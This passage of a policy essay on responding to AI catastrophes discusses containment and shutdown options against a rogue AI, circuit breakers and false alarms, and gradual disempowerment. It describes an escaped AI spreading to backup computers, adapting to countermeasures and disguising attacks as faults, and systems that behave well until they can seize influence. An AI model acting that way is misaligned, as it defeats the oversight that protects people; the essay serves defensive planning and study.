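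The grounding of flights has the clearest timeline. At about 3:30 p.m. on 13 November, communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports. According to The Korea Times' *US aviation shutdown blamed on L3 Harris installed router* (2026), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide because it could not identify the cause. Its contractor, L3Harris, stabilised the network by blocking two sites, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m.

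Explaining the failure took much longer. Three days afterwards, officials knew that a newly installed router had flooded the network with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, but not why, according to The Straits Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding*. On 30 November, L3Harris blamed two incompatible types of router, Lars Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. An unnamed person familiar with the inquiry said that investigators had reached no final conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

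The FAA therefore contained the problem before it understood it, because it had the authority to halt flights and could let them resume within hours. The halt caused more than 18,000 cancellations. Newsday's *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter* (2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the halt could have ended sooner if L3Harris had located the fault sooner. Slow verification made the halt longer and more disruptive, but it didn't delay the start.

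The same approach could save time against an AI. In the earlier hypothetical attack, people took six days to respond, including three spent confirming the attack and choosing what to do. If operators could disconnect the affected systems as soon as they noticed something wrong, they would finish in three days and could investigate at the same time.

It was harder to determine whether the November failures had a common cause. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, told the L.A. Times that so many failures were unlikely to be a coincidence. Herbert Lin of Stanford University thought a common culprit "very unlikely" but could not rule one out. The best evidence against a common cause came from Rob Karas, an official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, whose team compared the week's outages with those of the previous 52 weeks. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) reports that outages were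 up only "a little bit". A few failures had affected many people, and the publicity probably made the others seem connected.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the outages were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes. However, The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) relays a report that two unnamed people linked most of the outages to hurried attempts to fix security flaws with AI. If they are right, the outages were ordinary faults with a partly shared cause, not an AI attack.

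Experts can also mistake a fault for an attack. In November 2025, Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, broke its own network with a bad configuration change. Its systems recovered and failed again every few minutes, and its staff at first suspected a massive attack. The trouble began at about 11:20 UTC and was fully fixed by 17:06, according to Lokmat Times' *Global outage was caused by internal error, not cyberattack* (2025). Cloudflare was investigating its own equipment and nobody was trying to mislead it, whereas a hostile AI might hide its activity or make an attack look like a fault.

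### Who decides, and how much to shut down?

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an AI incident should set off an emergency response. Without one, officials could lose the first hours arguing over whether there was an emergency. Some governments have begun to prepare. China's national emergency plan of February 2025, for example, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). But officials would also need to know in advance who has the authority to shut down which systems.

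Gruetzemacher argues that only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly call for a response plan, since no plan could help where it is impossible. He wants governments to turn as many impossible cases as they can into costly ones beforehand, for instance by making sure people can always shut down power plants by hand.

Gruetzemacher then separates accidents from attacks. In an accident, no system is trying to take control. Many AI systems might interact too quickly for people to intervene, or people might become so dependent on AI that they could no longer manage without it. He recommends circuit breakers for accidents, because breaking the connection between the systems usually ends the problem. An adversarial AI would adapt to each countermeasure, so he recommends graduated escalation for attacks. Officials would begin with limited measures, move to harsher ones if those failed,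 and keep each in force until they had verified that the threat was gone.

His three classes of severity show how much people might have to shut down.

| Class | Scale of the shutdown | Response to an accident | Response to an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at most one data centre | automatic off switches and points where a person must approve | closer monitoring, isolation of the system, defensive AI |
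| 1 | important networks, groups of data centres or robots | emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks | network shutdowns and denial of computing power, with help from other countries |
| 2 | critical infrastructure on a wide scale | simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

A Class 2 shutdown would probably affect billions of people by interrupting medical care and supplies of food and water. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for when humans were about to lose power over the future, and would require very confident verification and approval at the highest political level. He admits that such confidence is unlikely to come quickly. This is the hardest problem for his framework, because a fast attack that called for a Class 2 shutdown would leave very little time to justify one.

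He suggests that leaders would hesitate less over a shutdown if they knew people could survive it, so stocks of food and medicine, along with backup power, could help leaders decide faster as well as save lives. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI companies agree on how to raise an alarm and practise doing it. Practice could reduce the time spent finding the right people and explaining the problem to them, though it couldn't make the choice itself easier.

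### What could governments actually switch off?

In another RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers an AI that has already spread around the world and can survive without people. He examines three measures the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the pulses damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer roughly estimates that covering a tenth of the Earth's land with strong pulses would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them. Many computers inside buildings might survive, while the power grid that people rely on could fail. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

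Shutting down the internet would be less violent but still very harmful, because hospitals, banks, emergency services and power companies depend on it. One option is to disable the central directory that computers use to find websites. Nine of the 12 organisations that run it are based in the United States. But many networks keep their own copies, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need the directory. Physically disconnecting the main exchanges would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Vermeer thinks nobody could disconnect the whole internet that way quickly enough to help. Even if a shutdown worked, people would have to search for the AI without the internet.

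The third measure is to use other AI programs to delete the rogue one or use up its computing power. Vermeer considers this more promising but highly speculative. These programs might need so much freedom to defeat a rogue AI that they would be hard to control themselves.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three measures is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis because coordination is too slow to begin during one. But he chose an extreme case and deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which would be much faster and do far less harm if people caught the AI early. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an AI has escaped but before it has secured backup computers, when it still depends on equipment that people can identify. If detection took a week longer, the AI might have spread from one building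 to every continent.

Even local shutdowns need preparation. Players in the RAND exercise asked which vehicles, robots and control systems they could switch off separately, and doubted whether the government could carry out a large shutdown at all. Smith and colleagues report that the players wanted a detailed plan for finding, tracking and shutting down the affected machines.

### Removing the AI and recovering

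Containment stops an AI from doing more damage, but copies may remain. Gruetzemacher warns that if people lifted the restrictions too early, they would face the AI again, and it might have learned from its first attempt. Removal can take years. Conficker, a worm with no intelligence to help it resist removal, appeared in 2008 and was still on roughly 400,000 computers in 2015, although security companies had long known how to delete it.

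The surest remedy would be to replace the affected computers and network equipment, or to leave them disconnected indefinitely. Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would go that far unless the damage was already close to threatening humanity's survival. He suggests restarting machines in a restricted "safe mode" while people check them. The time available for those checks would depend on what had been shut down. An office might manage without part of its network for months, but a hospital on backup power would need the checks finished much sooner.

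### Should the response be automatic?

An automatic response takes the most urgent steps without waiting for a human decision. The circuit breaker that interrupted the 2010 flash crash acted before officials could have met to discuss it. If an attack takes minutes, an automatic response may be the only way to stop it in time, although it also acts on false alarms.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the headquarters of North American air defence showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. Fighter planes took off, as did the plane meant to carry President Carter in a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Within minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars, found no missiles and called off the alert. An automatic system that launched missiles whenever those screens showed an attack would have started a nuclear war.

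The early reactions that night were reversible because the planes could land again, but nobody could have recalled a missile. This distinction is also useful for AI. Suppose a circuit breaker checks a network once a minute and wrongly detects an attack once in every million checks. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the breaker would trip by mistake about once every two years. If a real attack happened once in 50 years, there would be about 26 false alarms for each real one. If the breaker disconnected the network for ten minutes each time, the false alarms would cause less than four and a half hours of downtime over the 50 years, but if it cut off a country's electricity for a week each time, they would leave the country without power for a total of half a year.

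Gruetzemacher similarly considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2 shutdowns because a false alarm would do so much harm. He makes an exception, with extremely high thresholds, for cases where an AI has already damaged people's ability to respond. He also wants the failure of a circuit breaker to leave the system disconnected, so that an attacker gains nothing by disabling the breaker. That is sensible for an experimental AI, but in a hospital or an air traffic control centre, disconnection could itself put lives at risk.

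Automatic responses are most worrying between armed forces. If two countries let software answer attacks, a false alarm on one side could set off a real strike, which the other side's software would answer. The military analyst Paul Scharre calls this a "flash war". He points out that no one can pause a fight between two armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

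Keeping a person in charge also has drawbacks. If approval takes 20 minutes and a worm reaches most of its targets in ten, as Slammer did, the approval comes too late. A person who has only a few minutes may accept whatever the computer recommends. People can also act more drastically when they are uncertain. In the RAND exercise, players who didn't know whether more attacks were coming leaned towards more aggressive responses.

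The most reasonable compromise is to automate brief, local and reversible measures and require human approval for the rest. This would stop some smaller attacks and give people longer to decide about others, but it wouldn't stop an attack that was very fast and worldwide from the start. Gruetzemacher notes that governments could introduce circuit breakers with relatively little political difficulty, because markets, power grids and nuclear reactors already have them.

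### Defending at machine speed

Defenders could also use AI to speed up the other steps. Chan and colleagues think this might let defence keep pace with attack in cybersecurity, since both happen mostly on computers. For example, one AI could find flaws and another could repair them.

In biology, AI may help defenders less than attackers. It might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to one patient at a time. Institutions have similar delays. An AI might draft an emergency law in a minute, but a parliament would still need time to debate it, and the public would need time to learn what it required.

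Faster defence may cause new failures even in cybersecurity. In a statement quoted by the L.A. Times, Senator Mark Warner said AI can find flaws in huge numbers of systems, which puts companies and agencies under pressure to repair them all at once. Clayton also said the rate of repairs and upgrades was rising. A hurried repair can break a system that no attacker has touched, and the accounts linking the November outages to AI-assisted repairs suggest this may already have happened on a large scale. Mullin suggested companies warn their customers before large repairs. That would give customers time to prepare, but it could also give attackers more time to use the flaw.

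People may also struggle to check what a defensive AI has done. Karas said his team asked an AI to test a web application, and it found a way to run its own commands on the computer behind it. Three testers with 60 years of experience between them could not work out how. If testers stopped to investigate every such result, the defence would lose much of its speed, but otherwise they would have to trust a system they couldn't follow.

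### Making dangerous actions slower

People could slow down the actions an attacker needs instead of speeding up the defence. A bank could hold unusual payments for a day, or a power company could require two people to turn keys before a plant changed its settings. In Luuk's simulation, approval delays slowed even the most capable searcher. He also recommends giving each AI only the permissions its task requires and dividing important powers so that no system or person can use them alone.

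Gruetzemacher similarly argues for controls that rest on physical limits and mathematics, because people don't have to outthink an AI to use them. One such control might require the hardware to check a secure code before a robot could act. These measures could also discourage an attack by lowering an AI's estimate of its chance of success.

A delay helps only if somebody uses it. If nobody looks at a suspicious payment during the day it is on hold, the payment goes through a day later. People can also approve the wrong request because someone has deceived them or because they approve hundreds a day and have stopped reading them. Delays also slow defenders. A power company that needed two approvals to change its settings would need the same two approvals to undo an attack, unless it had prepared a faster way to return to safe settings.

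Another objection is that delays would cost companies money. Companies use AI partly because it is fast, and one that added a day to every decision would lose business to a rival that didn't. The case for delays is therefore strongest where a mistake could be catastrophic and speed matters little. Far fewer people would notice if a laboratory took an extra day to approve an order for a dangerous virus than if every card payment took a day.

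### Slowing AI development

Slower development could give people more time to prepare before the most dangerous systems exist. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued for an "extra year or two", and a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" also supports slowing down. Suppose hospitals and water companies need two and a half years to secure their computers, but AI able to break into all of them will exist in two years. Delaying that AI by a year would let them finish six months before it arrived.

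A slowdown in AI development would help much less once an attack had begun. An AI that could strike in an hour would still need only an hour if companies built it in 2029 instead of 2028. The benefit depends on what people do with the extra time, and a slowdown would mostly postpone the danger if nobody prepared. People don't always use such time well. OpenAI had more than six weeks between the first signs of misbehaviour and the break-in at Hugging Face, and its agents still got through. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare their policies in advance, because progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal lawmaking.

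Another objection is that rivals might not slow down. If one careful company stops for a year and a careless one continues, the careless company may be the first to build a dangerous system. An agreement among all the leading developers would reduce that risk, but they would need a way to detect cheating, and governments would have to include developers in other countries. Negotiating the agreement could use up much of the time it was meant to gain. The careful company would still have some reason to slow down, because its own system might be the one that escaped.

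## Would a slow AI catastrophe be easier to stop?

A slow catastrophe would give people more time to respond, but they might not use it. Several researchers have described ways AI could end human control over the world without a surprise attack. The process would take years or decades. Much of it would happen in public, and many people would benefit from each step.

### How a catastrophe could happen without a strike

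Paul Christiano described one such process, which he called a "slow-rolling catastrophe", in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Companies and governments train AI systems to pursue measurable goals, because training needs a score. The systems become very good at raising the score, which isn't always what people wanted. A police department might reduce reported crimes without reducing actual crime. People notice some of these failures and correct the measures, but the systems then learn to satisfy the new measures, and human reasoning has less and less effect on what happens.

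The essay also describes a faster catastrophe. Training might produce systems that seek influence and behave well as long as doing so gains them more influence. If a war or natural disaster then disrupted society, many of these systems could fail or turn on people at the same time. Christiano gave no timetable for either scenario.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks, which come from one abrupt, large-scale event, from accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

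Her example takes place in 2040. Companies have been replacing workers with AI since the late 2020s, with little planning, and have eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. A healthier society might have recovered from the blackout, but in this one distrust makes it hard for anyone to restore order. Markets crash, people riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

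The process that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* needs neither a hostile AI nor a sudden shock. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, though far from perfectly.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work.
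3. As AI replaces that work, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI pursues the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies spend their growing profits on lobbying.
6. Eventually people can't command resources or influence decisions, and may be unable to feed themselves.

Taxes and armies illustrate the second and third steps. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and productive. One funded by oil depends less on its citizens and can more easily ignore them, and the same might be true of one funded by AI profits. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might not.

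Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable while their share of power shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy and food. Relative disempowerment could be hard to recognise because the economy would be growing quickly.

Andrew Critch wrote in 2024 that there was a 40% chance of people gradually ceding control to AI between 2030 and 2040 in a way that leads to extinction. In that scenario, he expected the last survivors to die between 2040 and 2050. This is one researcher's guess, but it illustrates how a "gradual" catastrophe could take less than a century.

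| Account | What goes wrong | Time | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI pursues what people can measure instead of what they want | not given | slow loss of influence, or many failures at once |
| Kasirzadeh | smaller harms weaken society | more than a decade in her example | rapid collapse after a shock |
| Kulveit and colleagues | AI replaces the work that gives people influence | not given; 10 to 20 years on Critch's guess | slow loss of influence, possibly extinction |

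These are arguments about what could happen. Nobody has measured how fast any of the processes would run, or shown that any of them would end in catastrophe.

### Why people might waste the time

In a gradual process, each month looks much like the one before, so officials may never be forced to make a decision. Existing tests might not help. According to Chin, AI companies typically check their models for dangerous weapons knowledge, hacking ability and the potential for sudden loss of control. A model could pass all these tests and still take over most of the work in a ministry.

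Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching broader trends, such as AI's share of the economy and the number of major company decisions that AI makes. In the United States, workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century, so a long fall would be easy to see. It would be harder to agree on how large a fall should count as an emergency. Kulveit and colleagues list such thresholds among the questions researchers still need to answer.

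The people best placed to act may also profit from waiting. A bank that has staff check every decision its AI makes will be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't. A country that limits AI may fall behind its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more a restriction costs, the more companies stand to gain by getting around it, so they expect limits on AI's influence to work mostly as stopgaps.

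Dependence on AI makes a slow catastrophe harder to reverse. If students expect AI to do all translation, few will train as translators, and the skill may start to disappear even before the AI is good enough. The circuit breakers that Gruetzemacher recommends for accidents would be a poor remedy for overdependence. They have to trip at a set limit, and gradual overdependence has no obvious one. Shutting the systems down would also do more harm the longer people had relied on them.

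Suppose a country is on course to lose control of its food supply to AI in 20 years. Today it could return the work to people in two years. Each year of delay adds a year and a half to the time needed, because experienced workers retire and nobody trains replacements.

| When the country starts | Time left | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| now | 20 years | 2 years |
| after 5 years | 15 years | 9½ years |
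| after 7 years | 13 years | 12½ years |
| after 8 years | 12 years | 14 years |

The point of no return comes soon after year 7, almost 13 years before the country loses control. Nothing unusual would happen that day, and a minister might think there was still plenty of time.

Finally, the people who object may lose the power to stop it. Dockworkers can win a strike because the port stops without them. If AI ran the port, they could stay at home for a year and nobody would lose money. Government payments would help them live, but they would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people would be solving an economic problem by trusting the government to keep treating them well.

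### Climate change and the ozone layer

Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total does not. Governments have known of the danger for decades and still haven't cut emissions enough, because they never had to decide on any particular day, companies earned a great deal from fossil fuels, and people built cities and power grids around those fuels. Many of those who will suffer most are also too young to vote or haven't been born.

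Time has still helped. Solar panels and batteries became far cheaper over those decades, and projections of warming by 2100 have fallen since governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. The delay has done lasting damage, but later action is still useful.

The comparison between climate change and AI fails in several ways. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air very precisely, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that there is often no outside standard for how well an economy or a culture serves people. AI may also be easier to reverse, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, whereas a company could switch off an AI system in a day if the company could manage without it.

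The most important difference between a slow AI catastrophe and climate change is that AI could replace voters, workers and soldiers, which could weaken the people trying to restrain it. Most opponents of climate change still have the political rights they had before. On the other hand, AI, unlike coal, might help to solve the problems it causes.

The ozone layer is a good example of people reversing a slow harm. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed to limit the gases under the Montreal Protocol, which every country eventually joined. In 2023, UN-backed scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level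 by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Governments had some advantages in that case. A few companies made the gases and could sell substitutes, and most customers hardly noticed the change. Only a few companies build the leading AI models also. But AI is closer to fossil fuels in how many businesses want to use it, and a company that wants to save on wages may see no good substitute for it.

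Even this success took 13 years from the first warning to the treaty. If scientists gave an equally clear warning about AI in 2030, governments responding at the same pace would sign a treaty in 2043, when, on Critch's timetable, the last people might already be dying.

### Would people really let it happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published online, suggests working on the risks of an AI takeover or a coup before more gradual ones. It argues that people will understand a gradual risk much better once it begins, and that they could use powerful AI to help them respond. A takeover or a coup might leave no such opportunity.

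This advice is sensible if problems stay about as hard to fix as they were at the start. The country in the food example could safely wait five years but not ten, and it would need to know whether it was waiting five years or ten. The help from AI depends on whether people can trust it, as the notes acknowledge.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that every feedback loop in their accounts makes matters worse, whereas people have historically organised against technologies that threatened them. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička thinks the professionals whom AI threatens may be better able to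 organise than earlier workers were. He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions.

His criticism is slightly too strong, because Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way. But he is right that there is little in either account about how people would fight back. His examples also show that resistance can fail. The machine-breakers won little that lasted, as he accepts, and the factories kept their machines. The screenwriters did better, though they struck while studios still needed them.

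Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause a sudden social break, even if technical progress is slow. A rumour can ruin a healthy bank in a similar way, when all its customers withdraw their money.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether everyone would lose power. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own companies and land, and AI could invest their money for them. Governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. The few dozen people who run the leading companies and countries would have strong reasons to keep control, and if their AI was honest, it would warn them that they were losing it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates it far more plausible that a small elite would end up with most of the power, or that AI would seek power for itself. Its guess is that either of those is about ten times as likely as all humans losing power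 to successfully aligned AI (AI that does what people intend).

One of the paper's authors, answering a similar criticism online, was sympathetic to much of it but could still imagine serious disempowerment without a takeover. The critic had assumed that society wouldn't give AI systems strong legal rights before they were aligned, and the author expected that assumption to fail first. If AI systems could own property, human owners would no longer collect all the income. An author also doubted that obedient AI would be enough, because people's wishes conflict. For example, someone might want to know the truth about the future but never hear bad news, and an AI could satisfy the second wish for years.

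The paper answers the point about ownership with a historical example. England's landed aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. In a comment on Kulveit's 2025 forum post *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett used the same example to argue that a peaceful decline in human power might not be bad either, since most people don't regard the decline of the aristocracy as a bad thing. However, the aristocrats' descendants could still vote, work and buy food, none of which people could count on after absolute disempowerment.

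The critics are more convincing about who would lose power first. Kulveit and colleagues give a much clearer explanation of how ordinary people could lose influence than of how a president with honest AI advisers would. But if a few hundred people controlled everything, that would still be a catastrophe for almost everyone else, and it could happen just as slowly.

### What speed changes

An AI catastrophe could unfold slowly and still be dangerous. Slowness probably helps on average, because each additional year brings another chance to notice the problem, hold an election or change a law. It helps most while people still have the means to act. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing work to AI doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment as long as people keep real decision rights, can replace the systems and have institutions able to change the arrangement. Governments could protect all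 three long before people agree on how serious the danger is.

| | Fast attack | Slow decline |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely failure | people understand the danger too late | people see the danger but don't agree to act |
| What could help | restricted access, automatic shutdowns and plans made in advance | laws, taxes, elections and keeping skilled people in important jobs |
| What would help little | a long public debate | an emergency shutdown |

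Kasirzadeh draws a similar distinction. She recommends central monitoring of advanced AI and a coordinated emergency response for decisive risks. For accumulative risks, she wants separate bodies to watch each part of society and share what they find, so that somebody notices when small problems are adding up.

Speed therefore matters most in an attack that people would certainly try to stop, where a few days could decide the outcome. In a slow decline, the outcome depends more on whether people want to act and still can, so the claim that speed determines danger is too broad. If the decline were ten times slower, people would have ten times as many elections, but they might not use them to stop it.

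A slow decline could also make a later attack easier. The author who answered critics online gave this as one reason for studying gradual disempowerment. In the earlier hypothetical attack, people had ten days of warning and needed six to respond. If years of dependence on AI had raised their response time to eleven days, the same attack would succeed.
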